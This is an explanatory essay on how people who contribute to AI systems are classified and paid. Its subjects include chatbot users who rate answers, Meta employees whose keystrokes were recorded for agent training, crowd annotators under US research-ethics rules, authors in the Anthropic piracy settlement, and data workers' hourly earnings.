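In France, users of an app called Clic and Walk earned money, usually a few euros, for "missions" in which they photographed products on shop shelves, checked prices or gave their opinions. The company sold the results to brands. Prosecutors treated this as concealed employment, which is a crime there, and an appeal court convicted the company in 2020.

France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the conviction in April 2022. It held that the users weren't working under the company's authority, because they could abandon a mission halfway through, received no instructions while doing it, and faced no penalty for doing it badly. The company did check the results and could refuse to pay for a bad photograph, but the court did not consider that enough to make it an employer.

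Germany's Federal Labor Court had reached the opposite conclusion 16 months earlier in a case about much the same kind of photographs. The German case concerned one very active user, while the French case concerned the app's general arrangements. Still, the French court looked mostly at the company's formal powers, and the German court at how the incentives worked on the user. Under the French reasoning, a rating platform that merely accepts or rejects finished comparisons would be fairly safe from being found to be an employer. A platform that uses timers, takes screenshots and closes inaccurate raters' accounts would be much less safe.

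### What made the difference

| Contributors | Control by the company | Time | What they expected | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reCAPTCHA users | They had to type the word to continue | Seconds | A Gmail account | Dismissed |
| AOL community leaders | Training, shifts and reports | Hours a week | Free or cheap accounts | $15 million settlement |
| *Huffington Post* bloggers | Little over when or what they wrote | As much as they chose | Exposure | Dismissed |
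| Clic and Walk users | Checks on finished missions | Minutes per mission | A few euros | Not employees |

The company's control over contributors seems to explain the outcomes best. AOL called its contributors volunteers but supervised them roughly as an employer would, and it is the only company in the table that paid. The French users expected money, but that wasn't enough.

Whether the company benefited hardly separates the cases, because it did in all of them. Benefit matters more in disputes about unpaid interns, where US courts ask whether the intern or the business is the main beneficiary. A person who rates one recipe isn't learning a trade and contributes little to OpenAI.

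Expectation of pay is an awkward test because the company can set the expectation itself. Once Dana has accepted a feedback clause containing the words "without compensation", she can't easily claim that she expected pay. The Supreme Court refused to let the religious foundation's followers sign away their wages, but only after finding that they were really working there.

Dana's evening click therefore meets none of the tests for work. Nobody supervises it, it takes seconds, and she expects no payment. A different arrangement could count as work. Suppose a chatbot company gives a free $20-a-month subscription to users who compare 50 pairs of answers a day, and cancels it if their choices differ too much from other people's. At two minutes a pair, they would spend about 50 hours a month for the equivalent of 40 cents an hour. They would closely resemble AOL's community leaders.

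Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, falls somewhere in between. Visitors to the website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They get free use of leading models, and developers closely watch the ranking their votes produce. The company that grew out of the project raised $100 million in 2025. Because voters can come and go as they like, a court would probably treat them as one treated the bloggers in Tasini's case, whether or not the company is eventually sold at a profit.

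### Data that Zoom counted as its own

People also reveal preferences without pressing a feedback button. A developer can learn something when Dana asks for another answer, copies one or gives up halfway through. The rules for this information depend on whether the company classifies it as the user's content or as a record of how the service ran.

The terms of Zoom, the video-call company, show how much can depend on that distinction. The March 2023 version separated "Customer Content" from "Service Generated Data", which covered telemetry (automatic reports on how software is running), diagnostics and information about how people used the product. Under those terms, Zoom owned the service generated data, and customers consented in advance to its use for almost any lawful purpose, including training AI. A separate clause gave Zoom a broad license to use customer content too, including for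 AI training.

Users noticed in August and reacted angrily, mostly because they feared Zoom would train on their calls. Zoom replied that service generated data meant things like the times of day when a region used the product most, which helped the company balance its servers. It first promised not to train AI on audio, video or chat without customers' consent. A few days later it dropped the exception for consent and promised not to train its own or anyone else's models on calls, chats, shared screens, attachments or similar content.

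Under the earlier promise, the customer who could consent was often an employer or a school, not the people talking in the meeting. The final promise was an improvement, and went further than many AI companies go now. But it protected only what people had communicated, not telemetry, so the boundary between the two categories mattered as much as before.

Google now has a similar rule for Gemini. Whatever a user's settings, Google may process chats into anonymized data and use it to improve its services. Someone who has turned "Keep activity" off might reasonably think their chats could not be used in any form. Anthropic's opt-out covers "Materials", meaning the user's inputs and the service's outputs. A record that Dana copied one answer and ignored another is arguably neither.

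Under European data protection law, a usage record that Zoom or Google can link to a person is personal data, whatever the company calls it and whoever owns it under the contract. That person has the usual rights over it. Truly anonymous data falls outside the law, so companies have a good reason to argue about what counts as anonymous.

### Paid hours, unpaid data?

The question is different for employees, who are already paid for their time. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes for AI training. Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, explains that the software, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), would run on a list of work-related apps and websites and take occasional screenshots. Meta needed the recordings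 to build agents that can operate a computer. Staff could help "simply by doing their daily work", according to a memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026).

Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. Unsurprisingly, staff objected to training the agents, and Quartz (2026) reported that a petition against the program had passed 1,500 signatures. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) reports that by early June Meta had given employees a button to pause the recording for 30 minutes and let some of them ask for exemptions.

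On June 22, Meta suspended the program. Graham Turner of the technology site DIGIT reported that other workers across the company may have had access to some of the recorded information. Meta gave no end date for the pause, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*.

Meta had told employees that it wouldn't use the recordings to assess their performance. *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026) reports that 26 employees sued over layoffs in July. They allege that Meta used AI systems and keystroke monitoring to pick out people who had taken medical or parental leave. Nobody has proved this, and the keystroke data in the complaint may not have come from MCI. But the suit shows why workers care about what a recording is for, as well as whether it exists. Once a company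 has a detailed record of how each person works, employees have little besides the company's promise to stop it from using the record for something else.

Wage law is almost no help here because it is based on hours worked, and Meta already pays for those hours. US employers also generally own what their staff produce at work. Companies have long studied how employees do their jobs in order to redesign those jobs, and Meta could fairly argue that MCI continues this practice. On that view, the salary already covers the data.

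The opposite view is that the salary paid only for doing the job, and that a recording of that work is a separate product with its own buyers. AI developers pay contractors to record themselves using a computer. The actors' union won payment for reused motion capture, but Meta engineers have no such contract. If Meta's office staff had a union, the company would probably have to bargain before installing the software, since the US labor board held in 1997 that employers must bargain over hidden workplace cameras. German works councils have the right to approve or refuse technical systems that can monitor staff.

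California's privacy law has covered employees since 2023, so some Meta workers can ask what the company collected about them. The law doesn't entitle them to a fee or give them a general right to stop an employer from using their data internally.

### Should users' data count as labor?

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues proposed treating the data people generate online as labor that companies should pay for. It is usually treated as capital, a by-product of consumption that companies collect and own. On that view, people get free services in exchange, and governments can find other ways to support those who lose their jobs to AI. They argued that payment would encourage people to provide more and better data, and that supplying it could become a respectable source of income.

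Proponents of paying users for their data didn't expect companies to start voluntarily. A few big platforms buy nearly all of this labor, so they can keep its price at zero. The proposal therefore relies on competition from companies willing to pay, on regulation, and on "data labor unions" that could bargain for users and organize strikes.

In *The Dimensions of Data Labor*, Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) defined data labor even more broadly, to include any activity that produces digital records a company can profit from. Since that covers nearly everyone, they suggested six ways data labor varies: whether people know they are producing data, whether they know what it is for, whether producing it takes collaboration, whether the data is open to the public, how easily a company could replace them, and how much the activity overlaps with their jobs.

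These dimensions distinguish cases that wage law treats alike. Dana knows that her thumbs-up is feedback but may not know that the rest of the thread goes with it. She works alone, OpenAI keeps the result to itself, and millions of others could replace her, so she would have trouble organizing anyone. Meta's engineers also produce data that only the company can use, but they know what it is for, know one another, and are costly to replace, and the data concerns their own occupation. These differences probably help explain why nearly 2,000 of them opposed MCI within about two months and why Meta changed the program. ChatGPT's users have not mounted comparable opposition to its thumbs-up button.

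Economists who doubt the proposal usually point out that one person's data is worth very little, and reCAPTCHA is an example. Its inventor, Luis von Ahn, reported in 2011 that people were transcribing about 100 million words a day. At three seconds a word, that is roughly 83,000 hours of typing daily. Paying the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would have cost about $600,000 a day, or $220 million a year, but each person would have earned only about six-tenths of a cent per word. Processing each payment would have cost Google more than the payment itself.

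This objection is decisive against paying for each click but much weaker against collective payment. Songwriters also earn fractions of a cent when a radio station plays a song to one listener, and they get paid because societies collect the money for all of them. Money for chatbot feedback would be harder to divide, since nobody can say how much a particular thumbs-up contributed to a model. Equal shares would be simple but would reward careless and careful feedback alike.

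The other common objection is that users are already paid with the service itself. There is good evidence that such services are worth a lot to users. When Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered people money to stop using Facebook for a month, the typical participant in 2016 wanted about $48. Most people would surely also want more money to give up their chatbot than their ratings could earn.

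But feedback doesn't fit the idea of an exchange very well. OpenAI and Anthropic apply the same feedback clauses to subscribers who already pay for the service. People who never rate an answer also get the same free service as people who rate every one, so the service isn't really given in return for ratings. reCAPTCHA was closer to a true exchange, because people had to type the words to get an account. Feedback is voluntary, which also weakens the case for calling it work. It looks more like a gift, and the real complaint is that people may not know how much they are giving.

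In 2015 the European Commission proposed consumer rights for people who provide personal data instead of money in exchange for digital services. Its draft called the data a counter-performance, the legal term for what one side gives in a bargain. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that privacy is a fundamental right and people shouldn't be able to trade it like a commodity. The final 2019 directive avoids the term but still gives these consumers remedies when a service is faulty, as if they had paid money.

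Payment would also change the feedback. If a thumbs-up earned money, some people would write programs to click it, and others would click without reading. Companies would need quality checks, limits on who could take part and penalties for careless answers. Such controls made AOL's volunteers look like staff, so a company that paid for ordinary feedback could end up with millions of people who were arguably its employees. A company's lawyers would advise it to leave feedback unpaid or to buy ratings from a platform.

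"Labor" is therefore probably the wrong category for casual users, although it fits Meta's employees quite well. Dana would gain more from a narrower change in the terms. If she has opted out of training, a rating should let the company use only the exchange she rated, so it could still learn that she liked the curry recipe but would have to ask before using anything else.

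## Are annotators research subjects?

Someone who compares chatbot answers for money may have no copyright in the comparisons and no claim to a minimum wage, but she might still have the protections that US regulations give to patients in clinical trials and volunteers in psychology experiments. The main regulation, the Common Rule, grew out of abuses in medical and behavioral research. It protects people "about whom" researchers obtain information, so whether it covers a rater depends largely on whether a review board considers her comparisons to be information about her.

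### Who counts as a subject

*Protection of Human Subjects*, in the US government's online eCFR as of June 2026, defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information. The researcher must either get the information by dealing with the person and then use, study or analyze it, or handle private information that could identify the person. The project must also be research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

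If Dana were a subject in a covered study, a board of at least five people, including a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution, could demand changes to the study or refuse to approve it. Before she agreed to take part, the researchers would have to explain the study's purpose and foreseeable risks, and tell her she could stop at any time without penalty. The consent form couldn't make her waive legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence, though many commercial contracts do.

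Much annotation research would be exempt from most of these requirements. One exemption covers brief, harmless tasks for consenting adults, such as solving puzzles, if the answers can't be traced to the participants or wouldn't harm them if disclosed. It doesn't apply if the researcher has reason to think participants will find the task offensive or embarrassing, so rating sexual or violent text may need a proper review.

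The rule covers research that participating federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate, and institutions can also agree to follow it for other work. A university lab with a federal grant is covered. A private AI company that pays for its own research generally isn't, even if it publishes the results. The company can also argue that collecting ratings only to improve its product isn't research as the rule defines it. State law sometimes goes further. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to human subjects research no matter who pays for it.

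Private researchers may still have to answer the question when they publish. The checklist at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks about review board approval. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) answered that its annotation was "innocuous" and so needed no approval. That is a poor reason, because low risk can make a study exempt but doesn't decide whether it has subjects. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave a better answer. Its annotators judged whether rewritten policies meant the same thing, and the researchers collected nothing personal from them. But it also called the task "work-for-hire annotation", using a term from copyright law that has no bearing on who is a subject.

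### Labels about a picture, labels about the labeler

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) argues that researchers often get information *from* data workers that isn't *about* them. For example, when workers mark the parts of speech in a sentence, the researchers learn about the sentence.

In other studies the workers clearly are subjects. Kaushik had helped run an experiment that paid one group 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and another group the same plus 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The researchers compared the two groups' questions to see how the setup changed what people wrote, so the data was about the workers.

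Review boards disagree about the cases in between. Whittier College's policy suggests that interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not count as human subjects research. Loyola University's policy appears to include any published project that gathers data by interacting with people. The same annotation project could therefore need review at Loyola but not at Whittier.

To settle such cases, Kaushik and his coauthors compare hired labelers with researchers who label data themselves, which is common for small datasets. They argue that people who do the same task should have the same status. A researcher who labels 200 sentences isn't considered a subject of her own experiment, so a hired labeler isn't a subject either, but a member of the research team. Otherwise, every lab assistant who reported a measurement would be a subject. Employees and contractors can do identical work with different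 protections, but the three reply that a contract changes what people are owed, not whether the activity is work or research.

In *TherapyGym* (2026), a study of therapy chatbots, two licensed therapists who were also coauthors did the annotation, and the paper reports that the study involved no outside subjects. By the symmetry argument, two hired therapists wouldn't have been subjects either, though they would have had less say over the study and probably no credit.

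### How to avoid review by splitting a study

The distinction between "from" and "about" creates a loophole. Suppose a team pays people to write thousands of sentences, analyzes only the sentences, and releases them with anonymous worker numbers. That team may not need review. Another team then uses the worker numbers to study the writers. Geva and colleagues did something like this in 2019. They found that models trained on some workers' examples did worse on other workers' examples, and they trained models to guess who had written a given text. They never dealt with the workers and used only anonymized data, so their study may not have needed review either, though a single team doing both parts would have needed it.

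Removing names limits the harm that later analysis can do, but nobody checks how the original researchers treated the workers. A single team can also avoid that check by filing separate plans for collecting the data and for analyzing the anonymized version.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the rule, so that a researcher who obtains information about people and "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" it would need review. Boards would assess related studies together to catch teams that split their work. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) would explain what "about" means in information "about" people, and labor law would protect workers who aren't subjects.

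Adding "releases" seems sensible, though it could lead dataset publishers to delete worker ID numbers to avoid review. That would protect some workers' privacy but make it harder to find out whether a handful of people wrote most of a dataset. Reviewing related studies together is difficult because machine learning researchers often think of their questions after they have the data, so a board can't assess those questions in advance.

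The text in force in June 2026 still lacks the word "releases". OHRP is also in a poor position to write guidance. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reported that the government dismissed the office's director after six months. A committee that had advised on AI in human subjects research had its March 2025 meeting canceled and no others scheduled, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). In early 2026 OHRP did announce changes to the assurance that institutions sign, partly to clarify when the regulations apply.

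### Staff, subjects or representatives?

A preference label is harder to classify than a part-of-speech label, because "I prefer reply B" describes both the replies and the annotator.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates these meanings by what developers use the ratings for. Under the "extension" model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time for, and the designers can overrule them freely. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences."

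Under the "evidence" model, a rating gives designers reason to believe something about the facts or about a community's views. Anthropic's researchers took roughly this approach in 2022, when they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Under the "authority" model, the raters' decision counts because of who they are. They act as a "mini-legislature", so the panel must be random or representative, and designers must agree to be bound by its decisions.

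Coyne doesn't discuss research ethics, but the models suggest that raters who extend the designers' judgment resemble staff, those who supply evidence resemble subjects, and those with authority resemble representatives. The table applies this inference to four questions that Dana might answer in one shift. The choice of model comes from Coyne, and the last two columns are inferred.

| Dana's question | Model that fits | Role this suggests | Is the information about her? |
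| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | Staff | No, she applies the company's taste |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Expert adviser | No, it is about the drug |
| Is this song lyric offensive? | Evidence about a community's views | Subject | Yes, she is part of the sample |
| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | Representative | Partly, since her background may decide whether she is on the panel |

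The match between extension and staff is a good one, since the argument for it is nearly the same as the symmetry argument. But staff can become subjects for part of a project. OpenAI also surveyed the InstructGPT labelers about themselves and published demographic data on the 19 who replied. If the Common Rule had applied, the survey would have been much more likely to need review than the rankings.

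People who supply evidence are research subjects only when the evidence is about what people think. A doctor who corrects a dose is no more a subject than a consultant would be. But when raters stand in for a community, each answer is data about the person who gave it. The raters are subjects even if the developer cares only about the average, just as patients in a blood pressure study are subjects even though the study aims to learn about a population.

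The Common Rule has no category for representatives, and consent forms wouldn't give them what they need most, a guarantee that the company will follow their decision. Representatives may also be research subjects, because developers can build models of them. In "jury learning", Coyne's main example of the authority model, developers model every annotator in a dataset and then choose which groups should decide, and in what proportions.

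Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its raters' independence while removing those who disagree with it, so that the raters seem partly responsible for its choices. A developer could do something similar in research ethics, describing the same people as staff when a board asks about review and as the voice of the public when critics ask who chose the chatbot's values.

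### Do the ratings reveal what people think?

The case for treating raters as evidence of public opinion depends on raters having opinions about what they rate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that raters often don't. The researchers searched two datasets for similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests would be.

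One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, ratings of similar requests differed by 15 points or more in 240 of 673 comparisons, though some of those requests did differ in how harmful they were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in different words. PRISM showed people several replies side by side at the start of a conversation, so the other replies on the screen may have affected some of its odd scores.

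Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with a random selection of that person's scores. They then split the raters at the median, drew simulated panels of five, and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

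The 18.6% probably overstates the effect of filtering. The appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when the panels included only consistent raters, and 11 when they included only inconsistent ones. These add up to 28 of the dataset's 150 requests, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% seems to combine the two. Dropping only the inconsistent raters would have changed about 11% of the verdicts.

The measure of consistency is also debatable, because someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme will have varied scores and could look inconsistent. The consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter may partly have selected strict people. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

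The analysis itself reuses labels to study the labelers. The team tested whether raters' race, gender, age, income, politics or psychological traits predicted their inconsistency, and found that these factors explained very little of it. The team's proposed remedy would also make ordinary rating more like an experiment. Developers would repeat 5–8% of items in each person's queue, far enough apart that the person wouldn't remember them, and exclude or review people whose answers changed. This is quality control when a platform does it, but if university researchers published the results, the raters would probably become research subjects.

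### What a worker gains or loses as a "participant"

Being a subject would help Dana most if the task could harm her. A board could require warnings about violent material, limit how long she reads it, or reject the study. But under the argument from symmetry, a worker who spends weeks provoking a chatbot into abusive replies isn't a subject if the data is only about the chatbot. The main weakness of relying on "about" is that the harm comes from what she has to read, and is the same however the researchers use her answers.

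Freedom to withdraw gives Dana limited protection. She can already log off, and the Common Rule protects only benefits to which she is "otherwise entitled", which wouldn't normally include next week's tasks. If she withdrew, the researchers could generally keep the rankings she had already given them.

An annotator classified as a research subject could easily lose money. Research subjects are usually paid for their time, but minimum wage law doesn't normally apply to them. Review boards also have to guard against undue influence, so they may worry that a payment is too generous, which employers rarely do. In the question-writing experiment, someone earning only the basic 15 cents a question would have had to write 49 questions an hour, or one every 73 seconds, to reach the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

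Several voluntary standards try to combine the two kinds of protection. *Responsible Research with Crowds* (Silberman, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2018) urged researchers to pay at least the minimum wage, and pointed out that clients on Mechanical Turk could refuse to pay for finished work for any reason. NeurIPS's code of ethics calls for paying at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) also recommends getting consent and following review board practices even where no board has authority.

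Kaushik and his coauthors are probably right that calling every rater a research subject would stretch the Common Rule too far. They propose employment protections for raters who aren't subjects, which would work better if more raters were legally employees. Until then, a contractor who labels disturbing material for a private company may have neither review board oversight nor a minimum wage. Conferences can at least refuse papers whose researchers underpaid their annotators, but this doesn't affect companies that never submit papers.

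## How much does the category change what people are paid?

Contributors to AI systems are paid in several ways, some of them open only to people whom a law or contract puts in the right category. A developer can train on the same recording, book or ranking many times, but most contributors get one payment or none.

| Form of payment | Who can get it | Does it pay again if someone reuses the contribution? |
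| --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly wage | Anyone who works by the hour, though only employees have a legal minimum | No |
| Piece rate | Anyone who works by the task, usually contractors | No |
| Session fee | Performers, with a guaranteed minimum under a union contract | No |
| Payment for reuse | Performers whose union contract recognizes the later use | Yes, on the contract's terms |
| License fee | Whoever holds the copyright or controls access to the material | Yes, if the license expires or another buyer wants one |
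| Damages | Someone whose legal rights a company violated | Only for a new violation |
| Nothing | Users who rate answers, and most people whose web pages developers scrape | No |

Data workers almost always get a wage or a piece rate. When Dana compares two chatbot replies on her rating platform, she earns the same $6 whether her choice trains one model or ten.

### The Anthropic book settlement

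The largest payment to writers so far came from a lawsuit over piracy. Anthropic had downloaded books from the pirate collections Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued in 2024.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on the books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them. He compared the training to an aspiring writer reading and memorizing many books, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. But he refused to excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a central library, and he ordered a trial on them. *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025) quotes him as writing that if Anthropic later bought a copy, that would "not absolve it of liability for the theft".

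Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle before trial. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). She put the payment at about $3,000 per work, four times the usual legal minimum of $750.

The money compensates owners for how Anthropic got the books, not for training on them. Anthropic told the court that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. A book that was never used to train a commercial model could therefore earn its owners $3,000. If Anthropic had bought a secondhand copy of the same book, scanned it and trained on it, it would have owed them nothing under Alsup's ruling. In return, the owners gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying. They kept any claims about what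 its models produce and about anything it did from August 25, 2025.

### Which books counted

A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or an ASIN, the numbers publishers and Amazon use to identify books, and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The owner also had to have registered it either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide for writers, gives August 10, 2022 as the download date for this test. The table applies these rules to five hypothetical novels that all have ISBNs and were in the pirated files.

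| Published | Registered | Does it qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2018 | July 2018 | Yes, within three months |
| June 2018 | February 2020 | Yes, within five years and before the download |
| June 2018 | March 2023 | No, too late for either deadline on the download or publication |
| June 2010 | May 2019 | No, more than five years after publication |
| June 2018 | Never | No |

The deadlines come from US copyright law. An owner who registers in time can claim statutory damages, which a court sets without proof of loss. Registration within five years also makes the facts on the certificate presumptively true. An author has copyright in an unregistered novel but would normally have to prove an actual loss, which for one pirated copy may be the price of a paperback.

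Alsup found in the *Order on Fair Use* that Anthropic had pirated over seven million copies of books. The settlement's final list of eligible works had 482,460 entries. The share of works left out can't be calculated from these two figures, because the first counts copies and the collections held several copies of some books. According to the *Order on Class Certification*, neither side had systematically counted the overlap, though one estimate in their briefs assumed five million different works. On that estimate, the settlement covered slightly fewer than one in ten.

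Some owners objected that the tests were unfair. Several Italian publishers asked the court to add books to the list. Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reported that one author told the judge the list counted each registration number as a single work, even when the registration covered several books. Martínez-Olguín overruled the objections. She reasoned that owners of unlisted books had given up nothing and could still sue. That is true, though few of them could afford a lawsuit to recover the price of a paperback.

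### What each author receives

By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million and the judge gave them $101.6 million, a reduction that added about $195 to the payment for each claimed work. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan of $3,127.28 per work after fees and costs.

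Most authors share that sum. For trade and university press books, the default is an even split with the publisher, so a sole author would get about $1,564. Authors who publish their own books, or whose rights have reverted to them, keep all of it. Educational books have no default, and the split depends on the contract. A ghostwriter who wrote a book as a work made for hire doesn't own it and has no claim.

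The first installment, $2,203.56 per work, was due to go out in the week of November 23, 2026. The rest should follow once Anthropic makes its final payment, due within 30 days of its November stock market listing.

The settlement shows unusually clearly how a category can change what people are paid. If Anthropic copied two novels of the same length and quality from the same site on the same day, one could earn $3,127 and the other nothing because only the first had been registered for copyright. Registration usually costs less than $100. Publishers were often responsible for it, and the Authors Guild reports that Macmillan has offered to compensate authors whose books it failed to register. Every eligible work earned the same amount, whether it was a 300,000-word textbook or a picture book, and nobody had to work out how much it had contributed to a model.

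### Licenses that state the author's share

Under a license, an AI company pays for permission in advance, but the authors' share of most deals between AI companies and publishers isn't public. One of the clearer examples is from November 2024, when HarperCollins asked authors of some older nonfiction books to let an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, train on the books for three years. The company would pay $5,000 per title, half of it to the author, and authors could refuse. The author's $2,500 is about $940 more than the author's half of the payment per book in the Anthropic settlement, and a renewal after three years would presumably bring another payment.

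Authors at university presses may get much less. Johns Hopkins University Press told its authors in 2025 that it planned to license their books for AI training unless they opted out, and that it expected them to earn less than $100 per title from each license. Both groups own or share rights in books, so copyright alone can't explain why one group gets at least 25 times as much. The size of the publisher, the kind of book and the number of books in the deal probably matter, but the published terms don't show how much each one does.

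A seller can also collect a license fee for text it didn't write. Reddit, the discussion site, signed a deal in 2024 that gave OpenAI access to its users' posts. Users generally keep the copyright in their posts, but Reddit gets the money because it controls bulk access to them.

Alsup's ruling weakens authors in licensing negotiations because a company that can lawfully buy and scan a book has less need for a license. The appeals court's decision against Ross Intelligence strengthens the position of people whose work a developer uses to build a direct competitor. Even if training needs no permission, companies may still pay to avoid lawsuits or to get clean digital files.

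### What would it cost to pay for all the writing?

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text from scratch. They examined 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and made two assumptions. People write 30 words a minute, about as fast as a slow typist, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries. The cost is then:

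words ÷ (30 × 60) × $3.85

This comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words. They compared each result with an estimate of what the model cost to train, including hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. In summary, they put the cost of the text at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training, but their ratio for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with an unusually low training cost, is 6,000.

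A 70,000-word novel takes 38.9 hours at their assumed speed and costs $150. That cost depends heavily on the wage. Median pay for full-time workers in the United States was $1,235 a week in early 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), or about $30.88 an hour for a 40-hour week. At that wage, the novel costs $1,200. If the novelist also writes a more plausible 500 words an hour, the novel takes 140 hours and costs about $4,300. The Anthropic settlement paid less than $4,300 per book but far more than $150.

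The formula multiplies hours by pay, so using the US wage makes every dataset eight times as expensive. Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures to avoid being accused of exaggerating. Their method gives a price of $85,560 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but the fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million before printing.

The estimate isn't low in every respect, though. It counts all the words in a dataset as if people had written them, including spam, boilerplate and text that a machine generated. It also leaves out:

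- any time for research, thought or editing
- the value of a particular text to the model, which may be close to zero for one page among billions
- what the writers had already earned from a salary, royalties or advertising
- the recordings, labels and rankings that developers also need

The larger problem is that the cost of writing something is a poor guide to the price of using it. A reader doesn't owe the novelist $1,200 for one copy, because many readers share the cost. An AI company might owe more than a reader, since its product can compete with the novelist, but the estimate doesn't show how much more. Kandpal and Raffel discuss a similar objection, that an engineer who learns a programming language from a blog and gets a raise doesn't owe the blogger part of the raise. They are persuasive about how much human effort the models depend on, but less so about how much AI companies owe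 for it.

They also found that paying would have been very hard for most developers, because the text would have cost more than 10% of annual revenue at eight of the ten organizations they examined and more than 100% at three. They suggest royalties as one alternative, so that writers would earn more if a model succeeded.

### What data workers earn by the hour

Data workers' hourly pay is easier to measure, though the surveys are small. The Communications Workers of America survey of 160 US data workers, circulated on social media and through worker networks from April to July 2025, found median pay of $15 an hour. Full-time employees reported $21.00, independent contractors $20.50 and part-time employees $14.60.

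Before payroll taxes, employees and contractors are paid similar amounts, and part-time employees are paid the least. But contractors pay both halves of US payroll taxes, so their $20.50 is equivalent to about $18.90 for an employee. They also do more unpaid work; 56% said they weren't paid for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Contractors made up about a fifth of the sample, around 30 people, and some probably did specialist work for platforms such as Scale AI. The survey therefore can't show what the same person would earn under another status.

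In Kenya the figures are much lower. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 data workers in December 2025 through a messaging channel run by a local workers' collective. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, and about half the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. A worker in both groups would earn between $0.77 and $1.73 an hour, though the groups may not fully overlap. Workers who saw graphic content more often did not earn more, even after the researchers adjusted for hours and experience, which suggests that clients don't pay extra for the most distressing part of the work.

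Companies that recruit specialists publish higher figures. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts average US pay at $31 an hour in early 2026 and the top tenth at $100 or more. HireArt (2025), the staffing firm in the McKinney case, reported $50.25 to $64.97 for coding specialists and $24.87 to $27.56 for language specialists. These companies want to attract workers and clients, which is a reason for some caution about their figures, particularly if the figures leave out unpaid time.

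An interview study from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, found an even wider gap. Workers in rich countries with doctorates or similar qualifications could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour on rare specialist tasks. Most of those interviewed did general tasks, for as little as A$6 a day.

### Changing the label while keeping the worker

A Kenyan labeler and an American programmer are hard to compare because almost everything about their situations differs. Two small projects come closer to isolating the effect of the kind of work or contract.

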